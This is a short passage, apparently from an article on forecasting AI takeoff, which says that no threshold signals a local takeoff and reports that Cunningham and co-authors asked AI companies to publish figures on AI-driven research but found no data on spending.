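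No such threshold exists for a local takeoff. The most useful evidence would come from inside the companies, such as how much of their research budget they spend on running AI systems as researchers and what share of their technical advances those systems produce. Cunningham and his co-authors asked AI companies to publish both figures, but found no data on the first.
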